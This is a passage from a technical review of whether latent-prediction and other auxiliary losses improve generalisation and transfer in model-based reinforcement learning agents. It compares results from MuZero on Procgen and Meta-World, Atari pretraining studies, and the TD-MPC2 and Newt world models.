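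$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left( \ell_k^{\text{policy}} + \ell_k^{\text{value}} + \ell_k^{\text{reward}} \right)$$

Nothing in this loss requires the latent predicted for step k to match the encoder's output when step k arrives.

MuZero chooses actions using Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible action sequences, simulates their outcomes with the dynamics network, and spends most of its simulations on promising branches. The search usually improves on MuZero's initial action predictions, so MuZero also trains those predictions towards the search results.

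Anand and colleagues added one auxiliary loss at a time. For latent prediction they used the SPR loss, with MuZero's dynamics network as the predictor. The contrastive loss uses almost the same networks but adds randomly sampled frames as negative examples. The reconstruction loss trains a decoder to reconstruct the frames from the latents. This loss adds the error of the worst pixel to the average error, so that errors on small objects still count. All three losses train the dynamics network as well as the encoder.

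As a control, the researchers built a Q-learning agent with MuZero's encoder architecture and replay strategy but no planning. A second control also learned a five-step model like MuZero's but did not plan with it.

### Scores on unseen Procgen levels

Each agent trained on one of Procgen's 16 games, on the hard setting, for 30 million frames. In the main experiment, agents trained on 500 levels and then played levels from the game's full range without further training. The researchers rescaled each game's score with fixed minimum and maximum values and averaged over the games. The table gives medians over three random seeds, or five for plain MuZero and MuZero with reconstruction.

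| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Q-learning + model | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Q-learning + model + reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| MuZero + contrastive | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| MuZero + latent prediction | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Latent prediction and the contrastive loss were effectively tied. Both had higher medians than reconstruction, but that ranking is uncertain because scores across seeds ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 for reconstruction and from 0.57 to 0.64 for latent prediction. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 0.485 after 200 million frames.

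The Q-learning controls separate the effect of learning a model from the effect of planning with it. Learning a model raised the Q-learning agent's score on unseen levels by 0.09, although the agent never used the model to choose actions. MuZero, which also plans, scored another 0.05 higher. Adding a reconstruction loss raised the non-planning agent's score by 0.09 and MuZero's by 0.07, so an auxiliary loss can improve generalisation without planning. Latent prediction added 0.14 to MuZero's score, but Anand and colleagues did not try it on the non-planning agent, so we cannot tell how much of that gain came from the encoder and how much from the world model.

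Results on Chaser, a maze game with enemies, suggest that the world model mattered. The non-planning agent with a model scored 0.68, plain MuZero 0.24, and MuZero with latent prediction 0.89. A separate decoder trained on plain MuZero's latents could recover the player's exact position in the current frame but not in predicted ones. The researchers concluded that planning with a poor model can compound its errors. But the evidence is mixed. With the reconstruction loss, the model tracked the player's position several steps ahead, yet the median score on Chaser was still 0.24.

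The average gain from latent prediction also came from a minority of games. Scores on unseen levels rose by between 0.35 and 0.74 in Plunder, Chaser, Climber, Jumper and Miner. In the other eleven games they fell by about 0.04 on average, and in Dodgeball they fell from 0.77 to 0.41. In Plunder and Chaser, scores on the training levels rose by about 0.6 as well, so latent prediction mainly helped the agent learn the game at all. Climber and Jumper give better evidence of generalisation, because their scores both rose by 0.41 on unseen levels but by only 0.22 and 0.15 on training levels. Anand and colleagues also compared agents with equal training scores, and those with an auxiliary loss generally did better on unseen levels.

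### The number of training levels

The benefit depended on how many levels the agent had seen. These are the scores on unseen levels:

| Training levels | MuZero | + latent prediction | + contrastive | + reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

With 10 training levels, every agent played those levels well but nearly failed on new ones. From 100 levels on, all three losses helped. Latent prediction scored highest only at 500 levels, but the results for 10 and 100 levels come from a single seed, and those for unlimited levels from one or two. With unlimited levels, training and test levels are drawn from the same pool, so the gain of 0.15 shows better learning of the game rather than a smaller generalisation gap.

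Later work offers a reason why variety matters. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound on the gap between returns on the training levels and on all levels:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z;L)}$$

Here |L| is the number of training levels and D is the width of the range of possible values. I(Z;L) is the mutual information between the actor's latent and the level, which measures how well the latent reveals which level the agent is in. If the latent identifies the level perfectly and all levels are equally common, I(Z;L) equals ln |L|, and the bound is 0.68D for 10 levels and 0.16D for 500. Predicting the future can increase I(Z;L), because what happens next depends partly on the level's layout, and an encoder that has seen only ten levels can predict well by recognising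 them.

Garcin and colleagues tested a related loss, dynamics prediction, in Procgen experiments with three actor-critic algorithms. It improved PPG and DCPG, which train their encoders on large, varied batches of experience, but not PPO, which uses smaller batches. Randomly altering the images, which adds variety directly, helped all three. The researchers suggest that giving the actor information that holds across levels matters more than which quantity the encoder learns to predict. Latent prediction and the contrastive loss performed almost equally well in MuZero, which fits this suggestion.

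In the MuZero experiment, all four versions of the agent scored below zero on unseen levels of Heist and Maze, so these games provide little evidence about which loss generalises better. Zero on the normalised scale is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) compared PPO agents with random play on the same levels, using the easy setting, and found that random play scored below zero in most games. In Heist, a PPO agent trained for 8 million steps did no better than random play on held-out levels. Training for 25 million steps raised its score on the training levels but not on the held-out ones.

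The rule for choosing actions at test time can matter even more. In Miner, the same trained networks averaged 5.93 when they sampled actions from their policy and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, compared with 1.17 for random play. Comparisons between MuZero's variants are therefore more reliable than comparisons with scores from other papers.

### Held-out tasks in Meta-World

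Meta-World is a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer or placing an object on a target. Its ML-1 benchmark trains an agent on one task and tests it with new goal positions. ML-10 and ML-45 train it on 10 or 45 tasks and test it on five others.

Both agents handled new goals well. Working from numerical states, MuZero succeeded in every test episode of reaching, pushing and pick-and-place, and the Q-learning agent succeeded in at least 97.5% of them. Anand and colleagues used no auxiliary losses in these tests, where the high scores left little room for improvement.

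For ML-10 and ML-45, the agents learned from images for 50 million frames. Their input also included recent rewards, which helped them infer the current task. The researchers tested them zero-shot on the five held-out tasks, then fine-tuned them on those tasks for 10 million frames. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Agent | ML-10 training | ML-10 zero-shot | ML-10 fine-tuned | ML-45 training | ML-45 zero-shot | ML-45 fine-tuned |
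|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 | 55.9 | 10.8 | 78.1 |
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 17.7 | 76.7 |
| + latent prediction | 82.5 | 17.8 | 51.3 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 77.2 |
| + contrastive | 78.1 | 17.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 12.5 | 77.3 |
| + reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 | 74.9 | 18.5 | 81.7 |

Latent prediction gave no clear benefit on the held-out tasks, and on those in ML-10 it lowered MuZero's success rate after fine-tuning by 43 percentage points. But it also lowered success on the training tasks, by 15 points on ML-10 and 23 on ML-45. The held-out results may therefore have occurred because the loss interfered with learning in general, rather than because the encoder specialised in the training tasks. The loss also had a tenth of the weight it had in Procgen, and the paper reports no results for other weights in Meta-World.

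The samples were also small. The figures are medians over three seeds, except for MuZero and its reconstruction variant on ML-10, which had only two seeds. With five held-out tasks, each accounts for 20 points, so a 43-point gap is about two tasks.

To compare pretraining with training from scratch, Anand and colleagues added up each agent's shortfall from perfect success during fine-tuning. Pretrained MuZero and Q-learning agents both had smaller totals than their from-scratch controls, which they called weak positive transfer. Reconstruction did not improve on plain MuZero by this measure. The comparison did not include latent prediction, so it cannot show whether pretraining helped or hurt the agent that scored 51.3% on ML-10.

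### Why new tasks were harder

Anand and colleagues proposed several explanations. MuZero's data came from attempts at the training tasks, so its world model may have been inaccurate elsewhere, and the reward-based losses may have emphasised features that only those tasks needed. During fine-tuning, the agent still had to discover what earned reward, which may have been the main bottleneck however good its latents were. Its 15-frame memory may also have been too short for it to work out what a new task required.

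Two years later, much of the same team tested the explanation about narrow data in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023). They pretrained MuZero with latent prediction and no task rewards, using a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar observations instead, and then fine-tuned it on each new task.

This worked well in Crafter, a survival game with randomly generated worlds. After a million steps of fine-tuning, the pretrained agent's reward was 12.7, compared with 8.5 for an agent trained from scratch. In RoboDesk, a robot arm works with the same desk and objects in pretraining and fine-tuning, and only the reward is new. Pretraining sped up learning there but did not improve the final success rate. Broader exploration was not enough on ML-10's held-out tasks, where the pretrained agent's small advantage disappeared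 after about 20 million frames.

Walker and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar objects were the problem. Anand and colleagues had treated Meta-World's held-out tasks as new reward functions in a familiar environment, but these tasks also contain objects the agent has never handled. Its knowledge of the arm still applies, but its knowledge of objects may not. The original comparison between Procgen and Meta-World therefore involved more than new levels versus new rewards. The Meta-World agents also faced new objects, and had seen only 10 or 45 tasks, whereas the Procgen agents had seen 500 levels.

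The follow-up does not isolate the effect of latent prediction either, because the researchers did not test MuZero without it. In Crafter, they did compare transferring the pretrained encoder without the policy and dynamics networks to transferring the whole agent. The encoder without those networks gave worse results after fine-tuning, so the encoder alone did not account for the full gain.

The small number of tasks is another plausible cause. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes ML-10 and ML-45 as having relatively few kinds of task, and contrasts them with ML-1, where agents struggle less. But the paper also reports that the performance of MAML, an algorithm that looks for initial weights that adapt quickly, barely changed between training on 10, 25 and 45 tasks. If more variety would help, 45 tasks may still be far too few. McLean and colleagues also found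 that the benchmark's maintainers had replaced its reward functions without documenting the change, which makes many older results hard to compare.

More recent results support the idea that memory was a bottleneck. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani et al., 2026) reached over 50% success on the held-out tasks of both ML-10 and ML-45 without fine-tuning the agent's main weights. Its agent does not use latent prediction. It updates a memory during each episode, keeps summaries of earlier episodes, and has up to 25 episodes to adapt to a task.

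Its task was easier than MuZero's in one respect, because it received the goal's coordinates directly, whereas MuZero worked from images. Switching off the memory updates within episodes made little difference on ML-10. Najar and colleagues explain that when the goal is visible, the agent mainly has to identify the kind of task. An agent limited to 15 frames has far less evidence for identifying it, and could fail zero-shot even if its encoder suits the new task.

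## Pretraining on some Atari games and testing on others

A new Atari game is a harder test of transfer than a new Meta-World task because the images, rules and rewards all change. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lee et al., 2024) compared a dozen pretraining objectives on unseen games under one protocol, the Atari Pre-training Benchmark (Atari-PB). The objective closest to latent prediction did well on the training games but was below average on the most unfamiliar ones. In other experiments, pretraining helped most when the new game resembled the training games.

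### The Atari-PB protocol

The pretraining data are recordings of DQN, an early deep Q-learning agent, as it learned to play. Kim and colleagues took 200,000 steps of play from each of 50 games, 10 million in total. All the steps come from the first fifth of DQN's training, so the recordings mix poor and competent play.

Their network has three parts. The backbone, a 50-layer image network (ResNet-50), turns four stacked frames into a grid of features. A small "neck" compresses the grid into a latent of 512 numbers, and a "head" turns the latent into actions or predictions. After pretraining, the researchers froze the backbone and trained a new neck and head from random weights for each test game. Only the backbone keeps its pretrained weights, so a better score cannot come from a pretrained actor, critic or world model.

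The test games form three groups:

- **Training games:** the same 50 games.
- **Similar games:** ten unseen games from familiar genres, such as Assault, Pong and Seaquest.
- **Different games:** five unseen games with new kinds of task. They are BasicMath, HumanCannonball, Klax (stacking tiles by colour), Othello and Surround (avoiding trails).

The agents adapted to each game through either imitation or reinforcement learning (RL). For imitation, they learned to copy the actions in 50,000 frames of expert play. For RL, they played the game for 50,000 steps and learned with the Rainbow algorithm.

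A score of 0 corresponds to random play, and a score of 1 to a trained DQN agent or, on the different games, a Rainbow agent trained for 2 million steps. Because the reference agents differ, scores on the different games can't be compared with scores on the other two groups. Each average is an interquartile mean (the mean of the middle half of the scores) over games and three seeds.

### Objectives and scores

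Kim and colleagues grouped the objectives by the data they use.

Two objectives use single images. CURL, a contrastive method, trains the encoder to produce similar latents for two altered copies of an image. MAE hides most of the feature grid and reconstructs the image.

Three of the methods use video. ATC trains a frame's latent to match that of the frame three steps later and contrasts it with the latents of unrelated frames. A simplified version of R3M also contrasts the latent with that of a frame further in the future. SiamMAE reconstructs a mostly hidden future frame using the current one.

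The next group of objectives also uses actions. Behaviour cloning predicts the player's action from a frame, and inverse dynamics predicts the action taken between two successive frames. SPR predicts the latents of the next four frames from the current frame and the actions taken.

The last group of methods also uses rewards. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learns action values from recorded play while keeping its estimates low for actions missing from the data. It was tested with a squared-error loss and with a loss for predicting a distribution of returns. The Decision Transformer predicts actions from past frames and the return still to come.

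| Objective | Data | Training games: imitation | Training games: RL | Similar games: imitation | Similar games: RL | Different games: imitation | Different games: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random backbone | none | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| MAE | images | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| CURL | images | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| ATC | video | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
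| SiamMAE | video | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| R3M (simplified) | video | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour cloning | actions | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| SPR | actions | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Inverse dynamics | actions | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Decision Transformer | rewards | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
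| CQL (squared error) | rewards | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| CQL (distributional) | rewards | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.06 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that learning about objects and motion helps in all three groups of games, while learning about rewards or which object the player controls helps mainly in familiar ones. The imitation scores on the different games support this, with averages of 0.51 for the video objectives, 0.46 for the action group and 0.43 for the reward group. The order was reversed on the training games, where the video objectives averaged 0.19 and the reward group 0.31.

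The other scores on unseen games support the conclusion less well. On the similar games, the reward objectives beat the video objectives under imitation (0.20 against 0.16), and squared-error CQL scored highest under RL. On the different games under RL, all four groups averaged between 0.09 and 0.10.

The imitation result on the different games also depends on only a few games. In Othello, even the agent with a random backbone beat the Rainbow reference, while in Klax no agent reached 4% of it. The interquartile mean discards most of these extreme scores, so three other games largely determine the ranking.

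The amount of data mattered too. With 100 million steps of pretraining data instead of 10 million, distributional CQL performed about as well as ATC on the different games (0.50 versus 0.51), although the runs with more data made only 10 passes through it instead of 100.

Pretraining in general looks weaker when compared with training from scratch. Kim and colleagues report that the video objectives slightly beat a network trained from scratch with nothing frozen. With a smaller backbone and imitation on the similar games, the from-scratch control scored 0.16, and ATC, behaviour cloning and distributional CQL scored between 0.15 and 0.17. On the training games, the control scored 0.25 and the best pretrained network only 0.18. Unlike the pretrained networks, the control could adjust its whole backbone, so this comparison probably understates what they could do.

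### Where latent prediction ranked

None of these objectives is exactly the latent prediction that agents such as SPR normally use. Kim and colleagues' version of SPR still predicts future latents conditioned on actions, but it replaces the original loss with a contrastive one and drops the Q-learning loss. ATC also uses a contrastive loss to predict a future latent, but doesn't condition on actions. MAE and SiamMAE predict pixels.

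Under imitation, SPR ranked fourth of the eleven objectives in the table on the training games and eighth on both the similar and the different games. Under RL, it ranked third on the training games, second on the similar games and joint seventh on the different games. It beat MAE in all six comparisons and CURL in five. It did better than the video objectives on the training games and worse on the different games. On the similar games, it was about level with them under imitation and slightly ahead under RL.

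The gap between SPR and ATC on the different games could mean that including actions makes latent prediction less general. The linear theory gives a possible reason. A predictor that is given the actions favours features that different actions affect differently, and the same joystick movement can have a different effect in a new game. But nearly all of the gap under imitation comes from HumanCannonball, where ATC scored 2.8 points and SPR scored 0.8, which is below random play. SPR was slightly ahead in BasicMath. SPR was also trained for 25 passes through the data, compared with 100 for ATC.

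The use of actions alone does not explain SPR's weaker scores, since inverse dynamics also uses actions and was one of the two best objectives on the different games under both forms of adaptation. *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* (2022) likewise found that most of the benefit of pretraining on four other Atari games came from an inverse dynamics model.

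### Latent prediction without rewards collapsed

An earlier paper, *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Schwarzer, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2021), used the usual loss, which has no negative examples. Each encoder was pretrained and tested on the same game, so the images and dynamics were familiar and at most the reward was new. Even the reward influenced pretraining indirectly, because the main dataset came from DQN agents learning to earn it.

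Their method, SGI, combines SPR's latent prediction with inverse dynamics and a goal-reaching objective. For the last of these, the agent estimates how well each action would help it reach a chosen latent. Pretraining used 3 million recorded steps per game and no reward labels. The agents then had 100,000 steps of ordinary play to learn each of 26 games. These are the resulting scores, with 1 equal to a human's score:

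| Pretraining objectives | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.565 |
| Latent prediction | 0.009 | −0.054 |
| Goal reaching | 0.060 | 0.181 |
| Latent prediction + goal reaching | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.411 | 0.943 |
| Inverse dynamics + goal reaching | 0.512 | 1.004 |
| Inverse dynamics + latent prediction | 0.629 | 0.978 |
| All three | 0.679 | 1.149 |

Pretraining with latent prediction alone caused severe negative transfer. The encoders partly collapsed, and after fine-tuning on the same games used for pretraining, the agents scored slightly below random play on average. In an ordinary SPR agent, the Q-learning loss also trains the encoder. Pretraining had no such loss, and the stop-gradient and slowly updated target did not fully prevent collapse without it.

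Inverse dynamics prevents collapse because a model can't infer which action was taken between two states if their latents are identical. Adding latent prediction to inverse dynamics raised the median from 0.411 to 0.629 but barely changed the mean. Adding it to both other objectives together raised the median and the mean. All the agents used latent prediction during fine-tuning, so these differences come from pretraining. This is good evidence that latent prediction can improve a pretrained encoder, but only within a game seen in pretraining and with another loss to prevent collapse.

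How the agents fine-tuned their encoders mattered about as much. With all three objectives, the median was 0.429 when the encoder could change freely, 0.499 when it was frozen, and 0.679 when its learning rate was a hundredth of the usual rate. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that early updates damage the pretrained latents. Atari-PB's frozen backbone avoids this damage, but it may hide some of the benefit of pretraining.

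### A world model fine-tuned on new games

In *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022) transferred a whole planning agent instead of a frozen backbone. Their method, XTRA, builds on EfficientZero, whose training includes latent prediction. They first trained a separate EfficientZero agent on recorded play from each pretraining game, then trained one network to reproduce the action and value predictions of all these agents. Finally, they trained this network on a new game for 100,000 steps while continuing to train it on the old games, giving less weight to old games whose updates conflicted with those for the new one.

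XTRA was tested on five shooting games and five maze games, each time after pretraining on the other four games of the same type. Its scores averaged 23% above those of EfficientZero trained from scratch, with a median gain of 25%. The mean gain was 36% for shooters and 11% for mazes. Transfer was negative in two maze games, with scores 18% lower in Amidar and 5% lower in Wizard of Wor.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues pretrained on eight varied games and tested on five others. The mean human-normalised score rose from 1.29 to 1.87, but the median rose only from 0.33 to 0.35. Krull and Assault account for nearly all of the rise in the mean, and Seaquest's score fell by 32%.

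Similarity between the games mattered. Pretraining on mazes gave no gain on shooters, though it did no harm either, since XTRA could give the mazes less weight. Most of the gain also depended on continuing to train on the old games alongside the new one. Without the old games, the average gain across the ten shooters and mazes fell from 23% to 4%, and the score in Demon Attack was 45% below EfficientZero's. Training on the old and new games together from random weights gave no average gain, so pretraining contributed too.

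Xu and colleagues also tried transferring only parts of the network to the shooter games. Transferring the encoder alone was only slightly better than training from scratch, while transferring the encoder and dynamics network together gave most of XTRA's gain. They suggest that dynamics are harder to learn from little data than visual features are. When they transferred everything but froze the encoder, the agent learned faster at first, but the frozen encoder eventually limited its performance.

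XTRA does not isolate latent prediction, because both the pretrained agent and the from-scratch control used it.

### Negative transfer between games

Other experiments confirm that transfer between Atari games is unreliable. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) pretrained agents on ten games and found little difference between fine-tuning them on new games and training from scratch. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), pretraining a DQN agent on Space Invaders raised its later score in Breakout from 4.2 to 5.5 but lowered its score in Pong from 11.8 to 5.9. Pretraining for 200 million steps instead of 10 million gave neutral or negative transfer in many cases. The paper suggests that the cause may be a loss of plasticity, which resembles the capacity loss described by Lyle.

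More recent world models still transfer unevenly across games. *MHWA* (2026) fine-tuned a multi-game world model on five held-out Atari games, using 5,000 expert steps from each. The model was competitive with JOWA, an earlier multi-game model, in Pong and Yars' Revenge, but weaker in Robotank. Its Gravitar scores ranged from 272 to 375 over three seeds, so a single run gives little evidence about transfer to a game.

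*Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) measured how much each unseen game differed from the training games in its actions and dynamics. With one set of training games, the gain in progress was 25.4 points in Doodle Jump (distance 0.23) and 12.7 points in Pac-Man (distance 0.34). With another set, the gain fell from 19.8 points in the nearest game to 3.9 in the furthest. The method trains one agent to imitate several others and does not test latent prediction, but the smaller gains in more distant games agree with XTRA's results on mazes and shooters.

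### Variants of the same game

Atari games have modes and difficulty settings that change some of the rules or the appearance, so a new variant of a game is a milder form of novelty than a new game. *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Taiga and colleagues, 2023) pretrained IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, on several variants of one game and tested it on others. With the amount of pretraining data fixed, agents that had seen more variants generalised better. Their advantage could persist through 200 million frames of fine-tuning, which suggests they had learned a useful representation and not just a good starting policy. Larger networks were essential as the number of variants grew.

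In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu and colleagues (2022) also found positive transfer between variants in most cases when they fine-tuned value functions. Both studies got this result without latent prediction. When Kim and colleagues changed the modes of 21 of their training games, the objectives ranked much as they had on the original games, with the reward objectives on top. Success on a new mode is therefore weak evidence of transfer to a new game.

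A broader range of games also helped in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), which pretrained models to predict the frames of simple grid-based games. Adding new games to the training data reduced errors on five held-out games more than adding more recordings of the games already in it. But the benefit appeared only after the models had trained on 1,000 steps from the held-out games. Before that, no model predicted more than 3% of frames exactly, so zero-shot scores alone would not have shown the benefit.

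### Encoders organised by value

Atari-PB's conclusion about rewards does not hold in every study. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) pretrained a large Q-learning agent on recordings of 40 Atari games. The agent fine-tuned better on unseen games than the earlier methods in the comparison, and on new variants of the training games it clearly outperformed agents trained from scratch.

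*Value Explicit Pretraining for Learning Transferable Representations* (Lekkala, Bao and colleagues, 2026) introduced VEP, which gives each recorded frame a value that is higher the sooner the next reward follows. A contrastive loss then makes latents more similar for frames with similar values, including frames from different games, and less similar for frames with different values. A frame in which a shot is about to hit an enemy should therefore get a similar latent whatever the enemy looks like.

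Lekkala and colleagues pretrained encoders with VEP and other methods on Demon Attack and Space Invaders, froze them, and trained new policies on four other shooters. VEP outperformed the other pretraining methods, by nearly a factor of two in Phoenix. Those methods mostly organise latents by time, and none uses action-conditioned latent prediction, so the experiment does not show that VEP beats SPR.

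All six games reward the player for shooting enemies, and the researchers say VEP is limited to tasks with similar objectives. This is compatible with the Atari-PB results, where CQL also did well on similar games. A latent organised by progress towards shooting an enemy would be much less useful in Othello.

### Different images as an obstacle

An encoder can fail on a new game because it does not recognise what is on the screen. Objects in Atari games range from one or two pixels to a few hundred. Kim and colleagues found that MAE and SiamMAE did relatively poorly in games with small objects, probably because masking can hide such an object completely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (2025) found that encoders pretrained to classify a single object per photograph could overlook the opponent in Atari's Boxing, and that an encoder with random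 initial weights adapted better to that game.

Even an encoder that recognises the objects may keep each environment's latents separate. Lekkala and colleagues trained encoders on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot doing the same task in two mazes. An encoder trained to give similar latents to moments close together in time put the two mazes' latents in separate clusters. VEP's latents for the two mazes overlapped, and agents using it learned faster in unseen mazes. The clusters appear in a two-dimensional plot of only a few episodes, so they don't reliably measure how separate the latents are.

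Latent prediction can have the same problem. Its loss compares each predicted latent only with a later one from the same episode, so it can be low in two games even if their latents have nothing in common. An actor trained on one game's latents would then have little to reuse in the other. Multitask training may make the two games' latents more similar, because the games share a network of limited size, but the loss does not require it.

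## World models fine-tuned on held-out control tasks: TD-MPC2, Newt and MACR

A new control task usually differs less from the pretraining tasks than a new Atari game does. Walker Run, for example, differs from Walker Walk only in its reward, and the linear theory predicts that latent prediction is most likely to transfer when only the reward changes. In experiments with two planning agents, TD-MPC2 and Newt, pretraining on many control tasks made held-out tasks much faster to learn. But the agents trained from scratch for comparison also used latent prediction, so the gains measure the value of pretraining a whole agent rather than the value of the latent-prediction loss.

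### The shared recipe

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) builds an agent from five networks: the encoder f, a dynamics network that serves as the latent predictor g, a reward network, a value network that estimates Q, and a policy network that proposes actions.

All the networks except the policy learn together from short recorded sequences. The encoder supplies the first latent, and the dynamics network then predicts each later latent from its own previous prediction. Training minimises

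$$L = \sum_{t=0}^{H} 0.5^{t}\Big( 20\,\big\| g(z_t,a_t)-\mathrm{sg}\big(f(o_{t+1})\big)\big\|^2 + 0.1\,\ell^{\text{reward}}_t + 0.1\,\ell^{\text{value}}_t \Big)$$

with H = 3, so each further step counts half as much as the one before. Latent prediction has by far the largest weight, but the three terms are on different scales, so the weights do not show how much each one shapes the encoder.

TD-MPC2 computes its prediction targets with the current encoder, not a slowly updated copy, and applies a stop-gradient to them. The reward and value losses also discourage collapse. SimNorm splits each latent into groups of eight numbers and rescales each group to positive numbers that sum to 1. Hansen and colleagues found it essential for stable training.

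To choose an action, TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead. It samples 512 action sequences, including 24 from the policy network, and simulates each one with the dynamics network. It scores each sequence by adding its predicted rewards to the estimated value of its final state, with later terms discounted. It then samples new sequences close to the 64 best. After six rounds, it takes the first action of the resulting plan, and it plans again at the next step. Planning gives the agent another way to transfer what it has learned. If the dynamics network already predicts how Walker moves, the planner can use those predictions for a new task as soon as the reward and value networks have learned the new reward.

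One agent can control many bodies because it pads short inputs with zeros and ignores the action signals that a body lacks. To tell tasks apart, it learns a task embedding, a vector of 96 numbers for each task, which all five networks receive as an extra input. Because the encoder is one of these networks, the same posture can have different latents in Walker Walk and Walker Run. The agent can therefore learn partly separate representations for tasks that share a body.

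### TD-MPC2 on ten held-out tasks

Hansen and colleagues pretrained a TD-MPC2 agent with 19 million parameters on 70 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. They then fine-tuned the whole agent separately on each of ten held-out tasks, five from each suite, using only new experience. After 20,000 steps, which is only 20 episodes in the Control Suite or 100 in Meta-World, the fine-tuned agents' average score was about twice that of agents trained from scratch.

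The pretrained agent learned faster early on, but the fine-tuning curves stop at 40,000 steps, too soon to show whether it ends up better. The paper's ordinary single-task runs last between 2 and 14 million steps. The gain also varied between tasks. Hansen and colleagues suggest this is likely because some held-out tasks had no closely similar training task, and because the pretrained agent performed poorly on some of the similar training tasks that did exist.

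In the Control Suite, the held-out tasks were Walker Run, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop, Pendulum Swingup and Reacher Hard. The agent had trained with all five bodies, so these tasks test transfer to new rewards. The Meta-World tasks were Bin Picking, Box Close, Door Lock, Door Unlock and Hand Insert. The robot arm is the same as in training but, as in the MuZero experiments, the objects may also be new.

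A held-out task has no embedding, so the researchers gave each one the embedding of a training task they judged similar. Walker Run started with the embedding of Walker Walk, and Door Lock with that of Door Open. They tried no other pairings. The chosen embedding gives the agent information it would otherwise have to discover, and can also start it off with useful behaviour. An agent that starts Walker Run by walking forwards already earns some of the reward for running, even if its encoder has learned nothing of general use. The twofold gain could therefore come from any of the five networks or from the chosen embedding.

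The paper's ablations changed the policy, the normalisation, the form of the reward and value losses, and the number of value networks, but none removed latent prediction.

The learned embeddings give some indication of what tasks share. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings from an 80-task agent, tasks with the same body or objects tended to lie close together, while tasks with the same objective, such as running, did so less reliably. Door Open and Door Close were neighbours, but they were far apart without TD-MPC2's limit on the length of each embedding, so the pattern depends partly on that constraint.

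### Newt and MMBench

Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, extended the recipe to 200 training tasks. Their benchmark, MMBench, covers ten domains, including locomotion, robot arms, mazes, simple arcade games and 27 Atari games. It also has 20 test tasks, some with new bodies. (MMBench2, a later video dataset from *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), has ten held-out tasks of its own.)

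The Newt agent has 20 million parameters and keeps TD-MPC2's networks, losses and planner. In most experiments it received numerical states instead of images, including the console's 128 bytes of memory for Atari games, so its encoder did not have to recognise objects on a screen.

Newt first learned from 4,020 demonstrations, 10 to 40 per task, produced by single-task TD-MPC2 agents. This stage trained all the networks, and the policy also learned to copy the demonstrated actions. Newt then trained by interacting with all 200 tasks for a total of 100 million steps, about 500,000 per task. Half of each training batch still came from the demonstrations.

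To test transfer, Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned Newt on each of the 20 test tasks separately, without demonstrations, and averaged the scores over tasks and five seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, Newt scored 0.192 before fine-tuning, while the untrained control scored 0.013. After 100,000 steps, Newt scored 0.868 and the control scored 0.480. This is strong evidence that pretraining the full agent helps, because the gap is large even after five times as many steps as in the TD-MPC2 comparison.

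The control also did well, and the test tasks may be easier than the average training task, so Newt's high final score does not show that it transferred almost perfectly. Single-task TD-MPC2 agents averaged 0.38 on the 200 training tasks after 100,000 steps each, while the control scored 0.48 on the test tasks. Newt averaged 0.44 on its training tasks, about half of what it reached on the test tasks after being fine-tuned on each one separately.

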